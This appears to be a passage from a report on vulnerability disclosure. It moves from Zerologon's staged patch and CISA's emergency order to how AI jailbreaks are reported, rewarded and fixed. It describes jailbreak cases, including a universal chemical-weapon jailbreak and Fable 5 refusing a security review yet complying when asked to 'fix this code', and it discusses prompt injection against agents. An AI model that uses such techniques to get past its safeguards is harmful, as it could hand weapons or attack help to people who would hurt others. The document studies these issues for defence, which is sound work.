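Microsoft had the same difficulty on a much larger scale. The full fix was to require *secure RPC*, which encrypts and signs Netlogon messages, for every connection to a domain controller. An attacker without the session key can't produce such messages. But many companies had written their own versions of Netlogon for storage systems and other products, and some of these versions didn't support secure RPC. If Microsoft had required it everywhere on 11 August, those products would have lost their connection to the domain. Microsoft's *Netlogon Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2020) explained that the company was staging the fix so that other vendors could get updates to their customers first.

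The August update required secure RPC from Windows computers and from all domain controllers, but still let other devices connect without it. The domain controller logged a warning naming each device that did. Administrators could use the log to find the old devices, then update or replace them. Those who finished early could switch on *enforcement mode*, in which the domain controller refuses all insecure connections. Microsoft provided an exception list for devices that nobody could update.

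The second stage came on 9 February 2021, 182 days after the first. Monthly Windows updates from that date put domain controllers into enforcement mode, which administrators could no longer turn off. Any device that did not use secure RPC lost access unless it was on the exception list. Microsoft's *Netlogon Domain Controller Enforcement Mode is enabled by default* (2021) had reminded customers of the coming change in January.

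Six months was not enough for everyone. The developers of illumos, a free operating system, told CERT/CC in March 2021 that they were not vulnerable, because illumos does not act as a domain controller. They still had to change its software so that it could keep communicating with domain controllers that had the fix, and had done so by then. Tech Monitor reported that several users had warned that even the August update broke other important programs, including those for remote access.

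Tervoort's tests suggested that the delay left little danger. The August update also made domain controllers reject the trick with zeros itself, apparently by refusing logins that contained too many of them, and he couldn't get around this check. He concluded that installing the update on every domain controller was enough to stop the full takeover, so Microsoft had in effect separated the urgent part of the repair from the disruptive part. An attacker who got past the check could cut an old device off from the domain or perhaps take control of it, but that is far less serious than taking over the whole network.

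The arrangement was hard to explain, however. Tech Monitor described the August update as a temporary measure, with the full fix still to come, and Rapid7's *CVE-2020-1472 aka Zerologon Analysis* called the flaw "partially patched". An administrator could easily have concluded that there was no hurry until February, even though the August update mattered most. Microsoft rewrote its guidance on 28 September to answer customers' questions. The exception list also remained available after February, and an attacker could still impersonate any device on it, so Microsoft advised using it only as a short-term measure.

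### From the patch to an emergency order

| Date | Event | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August 2020 | Microsoft releases the first-stage update | 0 |
| 11 September | Secura publishes its paper and a testing tool | 31 |
| 14 September | Working exploit code is public | 34 |
| 18 September | CISA issues Emergency Directive 20-04; Samba releases its fixes | 38 |
| 21 September | Deadline for federal agencies to patch | 41 |
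| 23 September | Agencies' reports are due; Microsoft reports attacks | 43 |
| 24 September | CISA confirms attacks and offers a checking script | 44 |
| 9 February 2021 | Microsoft begins enforcement | 182 |

Few people paid attention to Zerologon in the first month after Microsoft released a patch, even though Microsoft had given the flaw a CVSS score of 10.0. CrowdStrike's *CVE-2020-1472 Zerologon Security Advisory* (2020) attributes the lack of interest to the absence of technical details. This was roughly the reverse of Badlock, which was publicized three weeks before it had a patch. Releasing the patch first is clearly safer, but many administrators didn't use the month to install it.

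On 11 September, Secura published a full explanation and a tool for testing whether a domain controller was vulnerable, but held back a complete exploit. Tervoort acknowledged that attackers could probably build one from the patch alone with some effort. According to Tenable's *CVE-2020-1472*, the researcher Dirk-jan Mollema posted a working exploit three days after Secura's publication and said others were already public.

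Secura's paper made attacks easier, but it also showed defenders why they should patch quickly. Whether it did more harm than good depends on how long the flaw would otherwise have stayed obscure. Microsoft's acknowledgements list two other researchers, Zhiniang Peng and Xuefeng Li, alongside Tervoort, so Secura may not have been the only group able to publish. Secura's decision to wait a month after the patch before publishing was reasonable, but the delay couldn't help organisations that had not noticed the patch.

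On Friday 18 September, CISA's *Emergency Directive 20-04* (2020) ordered federal agencies to install the August update on every Windows server that acted as a domain controller by 11:59 pm on Monday. Agencies had to take any server they couldn't update off the network. They also had to ensure that any new or reconnected domain controller had the update before it joined the network.

Each department's chief information officer, or an equivalent official, then had to confirm by Wednesday that the work was done. On the report form, agencies stated how many domain controllers they had and how many they had patched or removed (Brook, 2020, *CISA Asks Federal Agencies to Patch 'Zerologon' Vulnerability ASAP*). From 1 October, CISA's director would contact officials at agencies that had not finished.

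CISA gave five reasons for treating the flaw as an emergency:

- Exploit code was publicly available, which made attacks on unpatched domain controllers more likely.
- The affected domain controllers were widespread across the federal government.
- Agencies' information systems were at high risk of compromise.
- A successful attack would have grave consequences.
- The flaw was still present in agencies' systems more than 30 days after the update came out.

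The flaw was just as severe in August, and the government's domain controllers were just as widespread. By September, though, anyone could download an exploit, and some agencies still hadn't patched after having a month to do so voluntarily. CISA did not cite the CVSS score among its reasons, which was sensible because the scores have been inconsistent. Samba put the flaw at 9.8, and Microsoft's page now lists it at 5.5.

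The order bound the civilian departments and agencies of the executive branch. By law, CISA could not extend it to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or national security systems. The order also covered servers that contractors ran for an agency. CISA's *ED 20-04*, a web version with answers to common questions, explains that a cloud company had to patch its own servers and report to the agency it served. State governments, hospitals and private companies did not have to comply, though CISA strongly recommended that they patch too.

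### Attacks and compliance

CISA assumed on 18 September that attacks were already under way because the flaw was so easy to exploit. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft had seen attackers using Zerologon exploits on the Wednesday after the order, two days past the patching deadline. The next day, CISA's *Unpatched Domain Controllers Remain Vulnerable to Netlogon Vulnerability, CVE-2020-1472* said the agency was aware of active exploitation. It stressed that a network remained vulnerable until all its domain controllers had the update, so a single unpatched controller left an organisation open to a complete takeover.

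The evidence that agencies obeyed is weaker. CISA's *2020 Year in Review* credits that year's four emergency directives with getting more than 2.6 million systems patched, but gives no separate figure for Zerologon. Most of those systems were probably not domain controllers, because CISA's *Emergency Directive 20-02*, from January 2020, covered a flaw in ordinary Windows computers as well as servers, and ordinary computers are far more common.

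GAO's *Information Technology* (2020), a report by Congress's auditors, found that earlier cybersecurity directives had often been effective but that agencies did not always meet the deadlines. It also found that the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, had checked agencies' claims of completion for only some directives. For Zerologon, CISA promised to review and validate compliance, which would have answered that criticism if done thoroughly. It's reasonable to think the order sped up patching considerably, but no published number shows how many federal domain controllers were still unpatched on 22 September.

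### What made the order workable

Three days is very little time for a large organisation to change its most important servers, but agencies could plausibly manage it because the fix already existed and other organisations had been running it for more than five weeks. CISA told agencies to install a fix they could download, whereas the Commerce Department's 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 restricted who could use the model. CISA also asked only for the August update. If it had demanded enforcement mode as well, agencies would have had to find and deal with all their old devices over the same weekend, and some would presumably have broken things they needed.

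Many agencies missed the deadline in a 2016 directive whose fix was harder to install. The directive gave them 45 days to deal with flaws in firewalls and other network equipment. According to Smart Cities Dive, only half had done so within six months, and the work took about two years because replacing devices was complicated. The government eventually reduced the number of vulnerable devices from 11,474 to zero, so the order had some effect, but the deadline had little to do with how long the work took.

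Even a tested patch can fail on a particular machine, so CISA also had to tell agencies what to do when that happened. Two months earlier, CISA's *Emergency Directive 20-03* had let agencies protect servers by changing a Windows setting while they prepared to install the patch. CISA knew of no such workaround for Zerologon, so the only alternative was to disconnect the domain controller. Disconnecting it can stop people from logging in, but most of that disruption would fall on the agency that had failed to patch it.

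CISA could also check the result, because a program can detect whether a domain controller has the update. The script CISA offered for this, which Rapid7 says Microsoft developed, came out only on 24 September, after agencies had filed their reports. Until then, agencies had to use their own scanning tools or others such as Secura's. Such tests could give false alarms, and an agency relying on one could have spent its weekend repairing servers that were already safe. The published exploit code, for example, reported some Samba servers as vulnerable because it tested only whether the login succeeded, even though the secure channel prevented the attacker from doing anything afterwards.

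Finally, CISA had a list of the agencies, legal authority over them and a named official in each who was responsible for the work. Nobody had such a list of the people whose storage devices were vulnerable to SambaCry. Microsoft's enforcement applied much more widely than CISA's order because it didn't require a list. Any organisation in the world that installed the February update got the stricter rule, but one that had stopped installing updates got neither stage of the fix.

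CISA has since made this kind of order more routine. It closed Emergency Directive 20-04 in January 2026 because the flaw is now in its catalogue of exploited flaws, according to HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives*. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Closes Ten Emergency Directives After Federal Cyber Reviews* describes the catalogue as a standard way for agencies to identify and fix such flaws. The catalogue saves CISA from writing a new emergency order each time, but it depends on knowing whether attacks have happened, which is not always clear. When Microsoft patched a separate critical Netlogon flaw in May 2026, Belgium's national cybersecurity centre warned that attackers were exploiting it, according to CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerability in Windows Netlogon* (2026). Microsoft said it had no evidence of that, according to Tanium's *Critical Netlogon RCE on domain controllers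 (CVE-2026-41089)*.

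## Who receives a report of an AI flaw?

The Zerologon report had an obvious recipient, Microsoft, but it never reached the Samba developers. Someone who finds a jailbreak may have no obvious place to report it. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company had a formal process in August 2024 for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. Such schemes, known as *bug bounties*, were already common for ordinary software flaws, and Anthropic was just starting to test one for jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic now pay for certain jailbreaks, but only from researchers they have admitted to a private programme.

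### What AI vendors accept

The broadest evidence on reporting channels comes from a University of Edinburgh study, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025). Piao, Li and Woods selected 264 AI vendors from the market research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI-related categories. For each vendor, they searched the main bug bounty platforms, the standard files in which websites list security contacts, and the company's own pages.

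The study found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies, or 36 per cent. Forty per cent paid for reports, 16 per cent accepted them without paying, and the remaining 21 offered little more than a contact address. Among companies that provide models, only 8 per cent lacked a channel.

A channel for software bugs doesn't necessarily accept reports about a model's behaviour. Only 48 of the 264 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies at all, and those that did treated different kinds very differently:

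| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (planting instructions in text the model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Made-up answers | 1 | 6 |

The 27 per cent acceptance rate for jailbreaks comes from only eleven policies, so two companies changing their minds would raise it to 45 per cent. The data also end in August 2025 and leave out private programmes. A policy that omits AI flaws does not always mean the company refuses to deal with them. Cursor's policy did not mention them, but the company had fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run their own code. Still, a finder without contacts inside a company has to go by what it publishes, and most of the 264 companies had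 published either nothing on jailbreaks or a refusal.

### Taking a jailbreak to five developers

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets instructions for a chemical weapon out of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had any concrete route for jailbreaks. Both authors know the problem from the finder's side. Barton-Cooper has discovered universal jailbreaks, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments. In early August 2026 the main channels were as follows:

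| Developer | Channel | Open to | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Bug Bounty | The public | Out of scope, with possible exceptions |
| OpenAI | Bio Bounty Program | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks, tested on biology |
| Anthropic | General bug bounty | The public | Out of scope, but an email address takes them |
| Anthropic | Weapons-related bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks |
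| Anthropic | Cyber jailbreak programme | The public | Cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 |
| Google | AI Vulnerability Reward Program | The public | Out of scope, but users can send feedback in the product |
| Meta | Bug bounty | The public | Out of scope |
| SpaceXAI | Bug bounty | The public | Out of scope, but an email address takes them |

OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty in March. It covers risks such as text that hijacks another person's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI may also reward other flaws case by case if they offer a direct path to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A weapons jailbreak could easily offer a direct path to harm without having such steps.

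The researcher would therefore have to try OpenAI's private programme. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) took applications for two months and covered one model in one desktop product. It offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt got all five of its biology questions answered without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme ongoing, extended it to newer models and doubled the top reward. That addresses one of Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaints, that bounties open only for short periods. But applicants still need OpenAI's approval and must sign a non-disclosure agreement. The questions are also still about biology, so the chemical weapons jailbreak would win the reward only if it worked on them too.

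Anthropic's general bounty covers its infrastructure and code. The May 2026 version of its policy gives an email address for reporting jailbreaks, while Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, gives a different one. The company has a separate, invitation-only bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Since May 2025, Anthropic has also accepted reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats found on social media or other public sites.

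Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks much more openly. According to Quartz (2026), it announced a reporting programme for them on 1 July 2026, as Fable 5 was returning to service. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak in Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and can publish the finding once they agree the timing with Anthropic. They can also tell other developers about it. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

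Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. After the government's action against Fable 5, Anthropic badly needed to show that it had a credible process for cyber jailbreaks, and nothing similar had happened over weapons. The timing fits, but at least one other explanation is plausible. A convincing report of a weapons jailbreak may contain weapons instructions, so Anthropic has reason to want to know who is sending it. This would justify checking senders' identities, but it is a poor reason for not giving people outside the programme an equally clear way to report.

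Google's AI bug bounty, launched in October 2025, excluded jailbreaks, SecurityWeek reported, though Google encouraged people to report them by other means. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback tools in Google's product, they could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but they had nowhere to explain how the jailbreak worked and got no acknowledgement. A separate form for unlawful content stated that submitting it did not guarantee any action.

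SpaceXAI's bounty terms direct people with "model issues" to a safety email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to that address, attaching redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The essay suggests that developers may fear creating a written record that could help someone sue them later. This is a single case, though, and an understaffed inbox would explain the lack of a personal reply about as well. SpaceXAI may have acted on the report without saying so, but Barton-Cooper had no way of knowing.

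### Are jailbreaks just a matter of product policy?

The companies that exclude jailbreaks have some serious reasons. Piao and colleagues quote Google's view that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. OpenAI argued that model problems "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Other vendors said such behaviour was expected, or that they could not reproduce it consistently. On this view, what a model agrees to write is a product decision. Piao and colleagues draw a comparison with spell-checkers, which nobody expects to stop correcting the grammar of abusive text.

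The Fable 5 case gives this objection some support. Anthropic showed the report behind the government's action to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who built Microsoft's first bug bounty. She said Anthropic was not paying her. Fable had refused to review deliberately insecure code for security issues but complied when asked to "fix this code". The testers then carried out some further steps by hand. In an Atlantic article excerpted by Willison (2026), Moussouris called this "the model working as intended". People who consider it a jailbreak disagree with her about what the safeguard was supposed to block, and examining the model more closely won't settle that disagreement.

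Google's point about the user's own session is less convincing. It makes sense when the worst outcome is that users see something offensive they asked for. But if someone uses a jailbreak to write ransomware, the victims are other people, and they can't protect themselves by using the model differently.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute Google's claim that fixing these problems takes long-term research, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples, though it remains unclear how well such fixes hold up. OpenAI's and Anthropic's private bounties show that bounties can work for jailbreaks if the company defines success in advance, as OpenAI did with its five questions.

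Part of the disagreement is about how flaws are labelled. Vendors accepted 91 per cent of the AI flaws that their policies defined by a security goal, such as keeping one customer's data from another. They were much less willing to accept flaws defined by the technique or by what the model wrote. Most of these companies would probably treat a prompt that makes a model reveal a customer's files as a vulnerability, whatever the finder called the technique.

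The objection is stronger against assigning CVE numbers or paying rewards than against having somebody read the reports. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track harmful content through a dedicated safety channel, even if they leave it out of their bounties. Discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the publicly reported incidents that the researchers linked to these vendors, but only 5 per cent of the vendors accepted reports about such problems. The 41 per cent figure may be too high because the incident database relies heavily on press coverage, but the gap is still large.

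### Can a researcher get into legal trouble?

Looking for jailbreaks usually breaks a developer's usage rules, because the researcher has to try to get harmful answers. Software companies often handle the equivalent problem with a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow certain rules. In the Edinburgh study, 67 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI flaws had some form of safe harbour, compared with 18 per cent of the policies that did not mention them.

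These figures probably overstate the protection available to someone reporting a jailbreak. In its disclosure policy, for example, Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action over good-faith research that follows the policy. The policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models", but in it Anthropic also invites people to email it about jailbreaks, with enough detail for staff to reproduce them. A researcher who does so can't be sure the promise covers the testing behind the report. Anthropic also reserves the right to decide alone who acted in good faith, and its promise does not mention account suspensions.

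Longpre and Appel propose a firmer commitment. A developer would publish rules for testing and take no legal action against researchers without evidence that they had broken those rules. They have drafted legal wording that companies could adopt. They also note that terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, which can discourage people from looking for flaws. Automated collection matters for jailbreaks because a researcher may need hundreds of attempts to measure how often one works.

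Even a generous safe harbour binds only the company that offers it, so a researcher testing five developers' models needs five. No safe harbour can make it lawful to possess illegal material. Sexual images of children are the clearest example, because keeping or submitting them as evidence of a flaw can be a crime. Only one of the twelve reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared gave reporters guidance on this.

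### When one jailbreak affects several developers

Even if the researcher with the chemical weapons jailbreak reports it to the right team at one company, the other four companies won't know about it. Anthropic's disclosure policy asks anyone who finds a vulnerability in several AI services to send a separate report to each organisation. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, say a transferable flaw may concern a dozen organisations or more, and that reporting it to all of them could take a day or longer. The forms also ask for different information. In the twelve-system comparison, the shortest had 7 fields and the longest had 53.

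Developers could forward reports to each other, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that they do, even when a competitor's model plausibly has the same flaw. Non-disclosure agreements can also leave the finder unsure whether telling a second developer is allowed.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its member firms, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In principle, a jailbreak report could quickly reach several large developers through this agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use it heavily and to publish how much they use it. Without such figures, someone who reports a jailbreak to one member can't assume that the others know about it.

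Jailbreaks also carry over from older models to newer ones. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* reports that eleven jailbreaks already in its catalogue worked on Fable 5. 0DIN is Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws and doesn't belong to any of the five developers, and it has an interest in advertising its catalogue. But if the figure is right, a developer could learn quite a lot before a launch from reports about other models.

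Reporting is also more complicated when a company builds its product on someone else's model. A customer who finds a jailbreak in a shopping assistant may not know which model it uses, and the shop can't retrain that model. Piao and colleagues recommend that such companies either forward reports to the model's developer or disclose which AI services they depend on and direct finders to the developer's policy. This reverses the SambaCry problem, because the report has to go from the product maker back to the original developer.

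### One form for many recipients

FLARE-AI is meant to spare finders from having to fill in forms repeatedly. Longpre and colleagues first compared twelve existing reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC and several incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations after receiving a report. Many AI researchers had not heard of the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic, and even more had not heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC.

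Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found. People who file reports wanted a short form, while people who receive them wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem, so the designers made most questions optional and show only the relevant ones. A report goes through the system roughly as follows:

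1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If the answer to the last question is yes, the site directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities and does not take the report.
2. The other two answers determine which questions come next. Six fields are compulsory, and a reporter who wants to be thorough can fill in up to 30.
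3. The site turns the answers into a standard file that the recipients' software can read. The reporter can download it without the site keeping a copy.
4. The site suggests developers, coordinators and databases that the flaw seems to concern, and the reporter chooses among them.
5. The site sends the report to the chosen recipients.

When FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026, Zhu and colleagues called it a demo and said it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Reporters had to contact any other organisation themselves, using a report file and a list of suggested recipients that the site produced. A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave described the project as early-stage and dependent on developers choosing to take part.

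CERT/CC is probably the most useful recipient. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, the platform on which CERT/CC handles software vulnerabilities. CERT/CC's experts and an AI security team at the same institute review the reports that arrive there. If they think a report warrants action, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and other companies. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI security team, said that a person who reports a problem in one system isn't checking all the others for the same weakness. CERT/CC can do that, so a single report may lead to warnings for companies the finder hadn't considered.

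CERT/CC can then issue CVE numbers and publish *vulnerability notes*, its public notices about individual flaws. Its notes on Badlock and Zerologon recorded when it had notified vendors. A note about a jailbreak class could record when it had notified AI developers, which would let outsiders see which developers had known about the jailbreak and for how long. This would be useful even to people who accept NVIDIA's argument that models should not get CVE numbers.

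No one has yet shown that FLARE-AI gets flaws fixed faster. Longpre and colleagues leave its effect on reporting rates and on the speed of handling reports to future research. Making it easy to send a report to many recipients also raises the risk of a leak. A researcher with an unfixed weapons jailbreak should probably not send the report to public incident databases.

### An independent clearinghouse

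A form for delivering reports can't check the finding or get the recipients to agree on a schedule. Longpre and Appel, writing about a 2025 paper with 34 authors, proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to do more of this work. It would send reports to everyone who might have to act, including developers, model-hosting sites, app makers and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, it would also decide how long to wait before telling the public and handle developers' requests for more time.

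Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar body for jailbreaks, separate from the US government's planned clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity. It would accept reports year-round from users and outside researchers after checking their identities. Its staff would grade each jailbreak against a common standard and ask outside specialists whether the model's answers were dangerous. They would then tell all the affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a time-limited embargo. Once the embargo ended, they would help the finder publish, pay a reward from money contributed by the developers, and release statistics on how long each model's jailbreaks took to fix.

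This would let the researcher with the chemical weapons jailbreak file one report instead of going through five negotiations. Independent grading might also help, since Gleave says that developers who listen to FAR.AI's findings still dispute their severity. FAR.AI would be a natural candidate for some of this work, so Gleave has a stake in the proposal, but FAR.AI's work testing models also puts it in a good position to know where reports get stuck.

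The clearinghouse would hold an unusually valuable collection of working jailbreaks, so it would need excellent security. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge a similar danger in any central store of flaws, which is partly why FLARE-AI doesn't keep the reports. A clearinghouse could hardly avoid keeping them, because its staff would need the details to grade a jailbreak and help developers defend against it.

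An AI clearinghouse would also have less leverage over developers than a software coordinator has over vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave admire CERT/CC's system because no vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely, and the prospect of publication gives a slow vendor a reason to hurry. A responsible clearinghouse could not carry out a threat to publish the method for a weapons jailbreak that still works. It could publish that a developer had received a serious report and how many days had passed without a fix, which would embarrass the developer without telling attackers much.

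## What counts as a fix for a jailbreak, and how long does it take?

When a jailbreak report reaches the right team, the developer can respond in several ways, and most of them leave the model itself alone. A commercial chatbot is a model surrounded by other software, including standing instructions, filters that inspect the conversation, and account controls. The main options are as follows:

| Fix | What changes | Time in documented cases |
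|---|---|---|
| Blocking an account or prompt | Who can use the model, or which texts it accepts | No published figures |
| Changing the system prompt or usage policy | The model's standing instructions, or the rules for users | "Rapidly", according to OpenAI, but without a figure |
| Updating a safety classifier | A filter that runs alongside the model | About three weeks for Claude Fable 5's cyber filter, including government review |
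| Routing risky requests to a weaker model | Which model answers | No separate figure, since it depends on a classifier |
| Retraining | The model's own parameters | 77 days between two OpenAI releases, which had many other purposes |
| Withdrawing the model | Whether anyone can use it | Immediate for Fable 5 |

### Accounts, prompts and instructions

Blocking an account stops one customer, but anyone else who knows the jailbreak can still use it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on three models released in July, accounts above certain risk thresholds go to automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. OpenAI can then watch the account more closely, restrict it or ban it. The company calls this "a coarse tool" because it can catch people doing legitimate security work. An account may also belong to a business with thousands of users, so OpenAI lets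 such businesses label each user's traffic. It can then act against one person without cutting off the rest.

A developer can also block the wording of a known jailbreak. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) tested an automated version, in which a language model wrote text-matching rules based on jailbreaks it had seen. With one example of each of six kinds of jailbreak, the rules cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds more than 15-fold. They did considerably worse against variants that the researchers had altered. Rules like these are easy to test against the original prompt, but passing that test is only weak evidence that they will block variants of it.

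The *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. OpenAI uses it to tell GPT-5.6 when to ask for confirmation while operating a computer, such as before making a payment, partly because OpenAI can change these rules quickly if it finds a problem. But the rules deal mainly with careless actions. An extra instruction is probably a weaker defence against a jailbreak, which is written to get a model to ignore its instructions. Peng and colleagues tested a similar defence that added protective text to each user's prompt. It helped, sometimes more against altered attacks than against the originals, but giving the method more examples to work from barely improved the results.

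A new usage policy doesn't directly change the model's answers. It sets out what the developer forbids and gives the developer grounds for closing accounts. A developer can also settle a report by deciding that the behaviour was acceptable all along and changing the policy to match. If Katie Moussouris was right that Fable 5 was working as intended, this would have been the appropriate response to the Amazon report.

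### How Anthropic repaired Fable 5

Anthropic instead updated a *safety classifier*, a separate AI system that inspects requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Because the classifier is separate, a user who bypasses the model's refusals still has to get past it, as Anthropic told SecurityWeek in June. The separation also lets the developer replace the classifier without changing the model.

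Anthropic trains such classifiers from a *constitution*, a written list of what to allow and what to block. Another AI system uses the list to generate many example conversations, and the classifier learns from those. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) presents this as a way to keep up with new threats, since developers can revise the list and generate new examples.

The developer still has to decide how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a *safety margin*, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks anyway. With a wide margin, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier reaches only those requests, not the dangerous ones. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In a later post, Anthropic said it still blocked a large fraction of low-risk requests, such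 as scanning publicly accessible computer systems, although it did not consider them highly concerning.

According to Anthropic, the technique in the Amazon report reached only this margin. Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic trained a new classifier to target this behaviour and reported that it blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. In the remaining cases, the model might provide information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

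The government's order came on 12 June, and the model returned on 1 July with the new classifier. Anthropic has not said how much of those 19 days it spent on training, and it was also reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government. Nineteen days is fairly quick by software standards. Samba took slightly less time to release its SambaCry fix, and the Badlock patches took far longer.

The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, so outsiders can't tell how much it affected customers. Some increase was hard to avoid, because a classifier has little basis for telling an attacker from an ordinary programmer when both make the same request. The disputed prompt was a request to fix some code, and Anthropic lists debugging and fixing simple vulnerabilities among the harmless uses it wants to allow.

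Fable 5's biology classifier shows how long it can take to reduce such false alarms. Anthropic launched the model on 9 June with almost all biology questions blocked, because the alternative was a delay of weeks or months. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 7 August 2026) describes how staff rewrote the constitution to set out allowed harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, produced new training examples, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally blocked dangerous material. This took "several weeks" and, in Anthropic's tests, cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. Anthropic gave no matching figure for how many dangerous requests the new version missed.

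A developer in a hurry can therefore block too much at first and refine the classifier later. OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model at the time. The model's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and OpenAI accepted that this would hinder some legitimate users.

### When a weaker model answers instead

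When Fable 5's classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to a less capable Anthropic model. This makes false alarms less annoying, because a programmer whose harmless question is blocked still gets an answer. OpenAI lets users choose whether to retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model. Automatic rerouting is presumably quick to set up once a classifier exists, because the weaker model is already in service.

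People who need the strongest model still can't always use it. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology.

Routing also works only if the weaker model can't do the dangerous task. When Fable 5 returned in July, blocked cyber requests went to Opus 4.8. But Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had in the Amazon report and produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Someone using the reported technique might therefore have got much the same help from Opus 4.8, unless its own safeguards intervened. This finding supports Anthropic's argument that the reported behaviour was not especially dangerous, but it also suggests that routing did little about that behaviour.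 Routing could still protect against requests that only Fable 5 could fulfil. A proper test of this kind of fix has to include the weaker model's answers.

### Retraining or withdrawing the model

Retraining changes the model's parameters, and with them what the model tends to do before any filter intervenes. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added training examples in areas of biology where earlier models had been bad at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. It then tested the model's answers without the surrounding filters, using prompts that it had kept out of training:

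| Biology test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to the most dangerous requests | 95.8% | 94.3% |
| Safe responses to dual-use requests | 92.6% | 91.1% |
| Harmless requests answered without needless refusal | 91.7% | 98.9% |

The new model was much more helpful with harmless questions but slightly worse at handling dangerous ones. Its failure rate on the most dangerous requests rose from 4.2 to 5.7 per cent, an increase of about a third. Programmers call this a *regression*, a change that makes something work worse than before. Samba's first Badlock release also caused one by breaking an existing function, but its developers could find and correct the faulty code, whereas OpenAI has no equivalent code to correct. GPT-5.6 Sol also differed from the earlier model in many other ways, so the safety training may not have caused the decline. OpenAI relies on the filters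 to catch some of the remaining failures.

The reports on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 are dated 77 days apart, which roughly suggests how often a developer might be able to make this kind of change. That interval is a poor estimate of how long an urgent repair would take, because OpenAI was mainly building a better model. A new model can also require new filters. Some of GPT-5.6's classifiers detect patterns in the model's internal calculations, and OpenAI has to train and adjust these separately for each model.

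Withdrawing a model is the fastest of these fixes and the easiest to check, because nobody should be able to get an answer. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone on 12 June because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. But people using the model for harmless work lost access along with any attackers, and Anthropic still needed another fix before it could restore access. A less drastic option is to limit who can use the model. CNAS lists identity checks as a possible response to a jailbreak, and Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model, returned for a selected group of US organisations on 26 June.

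### What does a 99 per cent block rate leave?

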